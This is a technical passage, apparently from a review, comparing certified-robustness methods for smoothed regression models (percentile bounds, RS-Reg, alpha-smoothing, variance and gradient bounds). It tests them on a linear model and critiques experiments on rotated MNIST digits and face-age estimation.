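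The certified radius comes from the RS-Reg formula, with P replaced by the per-run probability that makes this binomial probability equal to P. With many runs, the required per-run probability approaches 1 − α. Trimming 35% from each end therefore requires about 65% of the runs to be acceptable under attack, while the median requires 50%. For a given region, the median always has the largest radius in this family.

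The camera experiments tested α-smoothing on three outdoor scenes with α = 0.35 and ten runs per prediction. With 3.5 rounded to 4 by the usual rule, the method dropped four outputs from each end and averaged the middle two, which gives the standard median. α-smoothing lowered the certified median error in all three scenes compared with the base model. On the scene from the RS-Reg experiments, it gave almost the same results as RS-Reg without widening the tolerance. However, Rekavandi and colleagues estimated the share of acceptable runs from 100 samples at 75% confidence, far below the 99.999% that Chiang and colleagues required for each bound.

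The percentile theorem gives a sharper certificate for trimmed means. With many runs, a trimmed mean is the average of the percentiles between levels α and 1 − α. The theorem limits all of these percentiles at once, so under any attack within the budget

trimmed mean ≤ (1/(1 − 2α)) ∫ Q_x(Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ)) dp, integrated from p = α to p = 1 − α,

and a matching formula gives the lower limit. For α = 0.35 and ε/σ = 1.44, the highest percentile it uses is the 96.6th, so the outputs need no known range. For the box edge, the result is ±7.2 pixels, the same as for the median. The acceptance-region argument gives ±10.6 pixels for this trimmed mean.

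### Variance and gradient

Zhang and Frank certify the plain average without counting runs in a region. Their starting point is that the average at the attacked input is a reweighted average of the outputs at the clean input. Each noisy copy gets a weight equal to its probability density around the attacked input divided by its density around the clean one. The weights average 1, so the shift in the average equals the covariance between outputs and weights. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. If C is the variance of the outputs, this gives

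shift ≤ √C · √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1).

For an output tolerance t, the certified radius is therefore σ√log(1 + t²/C). The worst case is a model whose output grows exponentially along the direction of the attack, so that its largest outputs coincide with the largest weights. The bound doesn't require a known output range, but it becomes wide at larger budgets. For the box edge at ε/σ = 1.44, it is ±13.2 pixels.

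The gradient of the smoothed model helps to rule out this exponential worst case. Write γ for the length of the gradient, which is the steepest rate at which the average changes with the input. A slope of γ accounts for σ²γ² of the output variance, and only the rest of the variance can follow a curve. The bound becomes

shift ≤ εγ + √(C − σ²γ²) · √(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²).

Only the gradient's length matters, and it can be estimated by comparing pairs of noisy runs. Estimating every component of the gradient for an image would take far too many runs.

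How much the gradient helps depends on how close the model is to linear. For the box edge, the bound is ±7.2 pixels if the linear part explains all the variance, ±10.3 if it explains 90% and ±12.9 if it explains half. At about 30%, the gradient gives no improvement over ±13.2. With a gradient of zero, the bound is ±11.0 pixels, so a flat average is easier to certify than a moderately sloping one. Zhang and Frank also derive tighter versions for outputs with a known range, but these require a numerical search instead of a formula.

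### A linear model as a common test

The methods are easy to compare on a linear model f(z) = a·z + b, because the largest change an attack can cause is known exactly. An attack of length ε can move the output by at most ε‖a‖, and it does so when it points along a. Under Gaussian noise, the outputs are normal with standard deviation σ‖a‖.

The percentile and gradient bounds both give exactly ε‖a‖. For the gradient bound, γ = ‖a‖ and C = σ²‖a‖², so the expression under the first square root is zero. The bound from variance alone is σ‖a‖√(exp(ε²/σ²) − 1). The table shows how far each method's certified interval extends on either side of the prediction, in multiples of σ‖a‖. The acceptance-region column is for the median with many runs, the most favourable case for α-smoothing.

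| ε/σ | Percentile bound or gradient bound | Acceptance region | Variance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.31 |
| 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.78 | 2.64 |
| 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.28 | 7.32 |
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.21 | 90.0 |

The variance bound is nearly exact for small attack budgets and useless for large ones. The acceptance region has to contain more than half of the outputs even for a tiny attack, so it is loose at small budgets, but it is close to exact at large ones.

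The percentile and gradient bounds are equal only if the variance and gradient are known exactly. With 10,000 runs at 90% confidence, the upper confidence limit on the variance is about 2.8% too high. This excess counts as possible curvature in the gradient bound, where it enters through its square root, 17%. For a linear model with a spread of 5 pixels and ε/σ = 1.44, the gradient bound grows from ±7.2 to at least ±9.0 pixels. The percentile bound is about ±7.4 pixels with the same number of runs and confidence.

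### What each method promises

| Method | Number it protects | Where the number must stay | Estimated from noisy runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bound | True median or other percentile | Between two percentiles of the clean outputs | Two order statistics |
| RS-Reg, basic form | One noisy run | User's region, with probability P | Share of runs in the region |
| α-smoothing | Trimmed mean of n runs | Region around the base output, with probability P | Share of runs in the region |
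| Variance and gradient | True average | Within t of the clean average | Variance and gradient length |

The probability P is separate from the confidence level. Even if the share of acceptable runs were known exactly, α-smoothing would guarantee an acceptable answer only with probability P, because each prediction uses fresh noise. The percentile and gradient bounds would be certain if their estimates were exact. But α-smoothing has the advantage that its guarantee covers the number the system reports, without the extra allowance that a sample median needs.

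The method centres the region on the base output, so it tests both whether the smoothed prediction is stable and whether smoothing has kept it close to the original. It can therefore fail to certify a very stable smoothed model. Zhang and Frank argue that centring the region on the smoothed prediction instead would invalidate the proof, because that prediction depends on the random runs. This is true if the same runs also estimate the share of acceptable outputs. Using one batch of runs to choose the centre and a fresh batch to estimate the share would solve the problem.

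### The MNIST rotation experiment

Zhang and Frank compared their bounds with α-smoothing on rotated MNIST, a set of handwritten digits turned to random angles. A small neural network predicts the angle from the 784 pixel values. The tolerance was 10°, and each certificate used 10,000 noisy runs on each of 100 test images. Both of their methods also used the known range of angles, from −180° to 180°. The table gives the average certified radius, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

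| Noise level σ | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.090 | 0.058 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| Variance and gradient | 0.078 | 0.068 | 0.081 | 0.156 | 0.207 |
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 0.049 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence levels in this table are 97.5% for the variance method and 95% for the gradient method, while α-smoothing uses P = 90%. The main comparison sets all three to 90%. There, the gradient method has an average radius of 0.210 at its best noise level. The best average radius for α-smoothing is 0.120, with no certificate for six images. The gradient method has the larger radius on 94 of the 100 images. It also has larger average radii in all six comparisons on simple two-dimensional functions.

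The advantage on MNIST comes entirely from the higher noise levels; at σ = 0.06, α-smoothing has the largest radius. At σ = 0.75, the variance method's small radius implies that the noisy outputs typically had a standard deviation of over 100°, about the same as for random angles. A network that returned a random angle regardless of the image would get a certified radius of about 0.27 from the gradient formula at this noise level, because its average output would be the same for every image. The radius of 0.21 may therefore mainly show that the smoothed model's output no longer depends on the digit.

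The reported accuracy seems to contradict this. At σ = 0.75, 95% of the predictions were within 10° of the true angle and had a certified radius of at least 0.15, and an average of nearly random angles could hardly be that accurate. The appendix describes the scored prediction as both the "clean model prediction" and the "smoothed model output", so the reported accuracy may be the base model's. That would fit the average error of 4.4° among images certified at a radius of 0.05, which is close to the base model's 4.5° on the test set.

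Zhang and Frank also attacked the smoothed model at σ = 0.5. In the 82 images where the attack succeeded within the search range, it needed a change 3.4 times the certified radius on average. In two of these images it succeeded inside the certified radius, which was too large by factors of 2.6 and 1.5. They attribute both failures to sampling error. But the certificate covers the ordinary average of the angles, while the attack targeted a circular average, which treats 179° and −179° as 2° apart. These averages can differ a lot, so the experiment is a poor test of whether the certificate is valid or tight.

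### Median smoothing was not a baseline

The comparison did not include the percentile bound. The closest method was α-smoothing with α = 0.49, which drops 245 of 500 outputs from each end and averages the middle ten. That prediction is almost a median, but its certificate was the weaker one, based on a region around the base output. The results therefore do not show that gradients beat median smoothing.

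A misreading of the earlier work may be part of the reason. Chiang and colleagues' median smoothing takes percentiles of continuous outputs, as Jiang and colleagues correctly describe it, and only the class labels of the boxes are discrete. But Zhang and Frank write that Chiang and colleagues "discretize the output space", and group their method with those that reduce regression to classification. The percentile theorem also works for any base model, but the α-smoothing paper wrongly describes the detection method as rescaling a classifier's outputs, which would restrict the models it could handle.

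### Estimating ages from faces

A second experiment used 100 photographs of faces, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, and a pretrained network that estimates age. With a tolerance of 6 years and σ = 0.75, the average certified radius was 1.65 for the variance method, 2.15 with the gradient and 0.82 for α-smoothing. α-smoothing certified nothing on 59 of the images.

A radius of 1.65 from the variance formula corresponds to a standard deviation of only about half a year. The noisy runs therefore gave similar ages, and α-smoothing probably failed because those ages were more than 6 years from the base model's answer. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the operator wants to know. The smoothed model is stable, but its estimate may no longer be useful, and Zhang and Frank report that its error grew with the noise.

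The percentile bound suits this case well. If all 5,000 outputs lie within 6 years of their median, the largest budget it can certify at 90% confidence is 3.24σ, or 2.43. That is more than the gradient method's average, although confirming this would require checking the actual outputs.

The gradient estimates in this experiment are also doubtful. For one face at σ = 0.06, the appendix gives a variance of 0.971 and a squared gradient length of 769. The slope alone would then account for a variance of 2.77, which is impossible because it is nearly three times the total. This is probably because the printed estimator multiplies the noise by the predicted age, about 28, rather than by its difference from the average age. With 12,288 pixel values and 10,000 runs, the estimator's standard error is about 3,500, while the true squared length can be at most 270. Subtracting the average age first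 would reduce the error to less than 10.

The certified radius given for that face, 0.109, equals the radius from the variance formula alone, so the gradient contributed nothing there. It is therefore unclear how much of the increase from 1.65 to 2.15 at σ = 0.75 reflects real information about the gradient.
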